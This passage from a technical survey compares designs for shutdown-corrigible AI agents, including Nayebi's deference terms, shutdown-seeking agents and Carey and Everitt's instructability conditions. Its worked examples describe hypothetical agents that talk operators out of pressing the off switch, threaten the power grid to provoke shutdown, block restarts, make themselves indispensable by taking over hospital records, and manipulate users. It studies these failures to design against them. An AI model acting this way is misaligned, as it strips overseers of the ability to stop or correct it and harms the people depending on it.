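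Deference could also give the agent a motive to control its off switch. This doesn't happen in a single round, because the agent earns +1 for waiting whatever answer it gets. Over many rounds, the agent earns +1 for each round in which it is running and waiting, and nothing under this term once it is off. Suppose each round of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, and the operator is 50% likely to press the switch. All the later rounds of waiting are worth 34 × 9 = 306, so persuading the operator not to press it gains the agent 153.

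If the agent discourages a press using only true statements, the truthfulness term doesn't penalise it. Nayebi expects the caution term to block statements that are true but misleading, and designers can include the chance of a press among that term's measures. But the agent could lose at most 0.5 × 21 = 10.5 that way. Giving the agent the same +1 for each round it spends shut down would remove its motive to discourage a press, but that compensates it for the press, which brings back indifference.

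Nayebi's theorem for many rounds avoids the problem by requiring the safety margins to be larger than anything later rounds could add. This can hold only if a reward one round later counts for less than a tenth as much as an immediate one, whatever weights the designers choose. The later rounds in the example are then worth less than 4, and the agent does not interfere with the operator. The bound on failures also grows at least tenfold with each additional round. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about an agent that plans far ahead, which is the kind most likely to interfere with its switch.

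The accompanying guarantee that people benefit is weaker still, because under Nayebi's definitions its condition can hold only if every round yields the highest possible task value and the agent makes no errors. Nayebi calls the framework the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, though Holtman had earlier claimed to meet the same five requirements in a different model.

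When the agent creates a new agent, the design copies the five terms into it. The software for heavy machinery doesn't get them because it isn't an agent, and the switch-access term covers only the agent's own switch. If that software lacks a stop signal, the design relies on the person who approves the work to notice.

The design needs a counterfactual about the agent's own action, as Armstrong's stratified indifference did, because two of its terms compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Here the comparison covers only one step at a time, so designers could test it by having the agent do nothing and watching the result. The design needs no intervention on the button and no rare event.

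### Agents that want to be shut down

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose an agent whose goal is to be shut down. Such an agent has no reason to disable its shutdown button, and a mistake in describing its task can't give it a reason to keep running. But it does have a reason to get the button pressed, which violates the third requirement of Soares and colleagues.

If the agent can reach the shutdown button, it presses the button and does no work. In a version of this in Carey's games, the programmers give the agent a large reward for shutting down. Both faulty and sound agents then shut down, and people get 0 on average. That is better than −1.05, but no better than never turning the agent on.

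To get any work out of the agent, people have to keep control of the button and promise to press it when the task is done. Suppose they will press it with probability 0.95 if the agent finishes the task, and with probability 0.99 if it threatens the power grid. An agent that maximises its chance of shutdown makes the threat. If the agent also prefers an early shutdown, the threat becomes more attractive, because the task takes longer than the threat. People could refuse to press the button in response to threats, but then they couldn't use it to stop a dangerous agent. If the goal is to stay off, the agent also has a reason to stop people from restarting it, just as Taylor's agent did under U_S.

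The goal of being shut down may serve better as a tripwire than as a way to get useful work from the agent. Designers could put the shutdown button behind a barrier that only a dangerously capable agent could get past, so that an agent with those capabilities would use them to switch itself off. This works only if getting past the barrier is easier for the agent than provoking people into shutting it down.

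A shutdown-seeking agent plans with the real probability of a press, without an intervention or a rare event, which gives it a reason to provoke one. If the designers told it to ignore how its behaviour affects that probability, it would in effect be planning under do(press), and it would no longer have a reason to finish its work in order to earn a press.

### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt define a shutdown instructable agent by what people need it to do. It is obedient, meaning it shuts down under the intervention do(request). It keeps the person vigilant enough to request shutdown whenever continuing looks worse to them than stopping. It is also cautious, meaning that stopping it has an average value of at least 0, the neutral level.

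Together, these three conditions guarantee that the agent benefits people, or at least does no harm on average. Suppose there are three equally likely situations, and the person can tell which one they are in.

| Situation | Value if the agent continues | Value if it stops | What the person does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | Lets it continue | 8 |
| B | −6 | −1 | Requests shutdown | −1 |
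| C | 2 | 0 | Lets it continue | 2 |
| Average | 1.33 | 0 | | 3 |

In B, stopping is better, so a vigilant person requests it and an obedient agent complies. In A and C, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore never worse than that of always shutting down, which caution ensures would be worth at least 0 on average. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's goals or reasoning.

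Without caution, the agent could make itself indispensable. If it takes over a hospital's records so that stopping it is worth −10 and letting it continue is worth −5, a vigilant person never requests shutdown. The agent is obedient and the person is vigilant, but people are worse off than if they had never turned the agent on. An indifferent agent has no particular reason to avoid making itself indispensable in this way. Caution also rules out a shutdown-seeking agent that does enough harm to provoke people into pressing the shutdown button, because the harm counts against the value of shutting it down. All three conditions can still hold for an agent that switches itself off at once and does no harm, so they don't guarantee a useful agent.

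Vigilance, unlike indifference, also requires an instructable agent to make sure that people know enough to stop it when they should. The agent may still manipulate them in other ways. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person wouldn't stop it, because the cure makes continuing worthwhile overall.

Carey and Everitt also compare instructability with shutdown alignment, which requires only that an agent shut down whenever people would be better off if it did. The CIRL agents behind the off-switch game aim at this. One shutdown-aligned chatbot manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and does the opposite of what the manipulated user asks. This serves the user's original values, but it would be worth −1 to a user who wanted to be obeyed, while shutting down would be worth 0. Carey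 and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it does at least as well as shutting down under every change in people's values and behaviour that leaves them vigilant. Obedience therefore protects people who change their minds, as well as people whose wishes the agent has misunderstood.

The definition of obedience again uses the intervention. If obedience were judged only on requests that actually occur, an agent could pass by preventing anyone from asking it to stop. Testing the agent under do(request) rules this out. Taylor's agent uses the intervention to decide what to value, whereas this definition uses it to test the agent's behaviour. The obedient agent can still use real probabilities for everything else, so it need not accept bad bets.

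Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises the ordinary goal subject to the three conditions. If some policy meets them all, the algorithm returns an instructable one. But vigilance and caution both refer to what is good for people, so the algorithm needs people's true utility function. Designers who had that function could tell the agent to maximise it and would have much less need for an off button.

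In practice, designers would have to approximate the two conditions, human vigilance and agent caution. To help people stay vigilant, Carey and Everitt suggest having AI advisers debate a plan's merits, training the agent to explain the consequences of its plans, and using interpretability tools to detect lies. Indifference methods could also reduce the agent's incentive to lie. For caution, they suggest penalizing large or irreversible effects, which doesn't require an exact account of people's values. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short, because the proof requires that people are certain to be vigilant.
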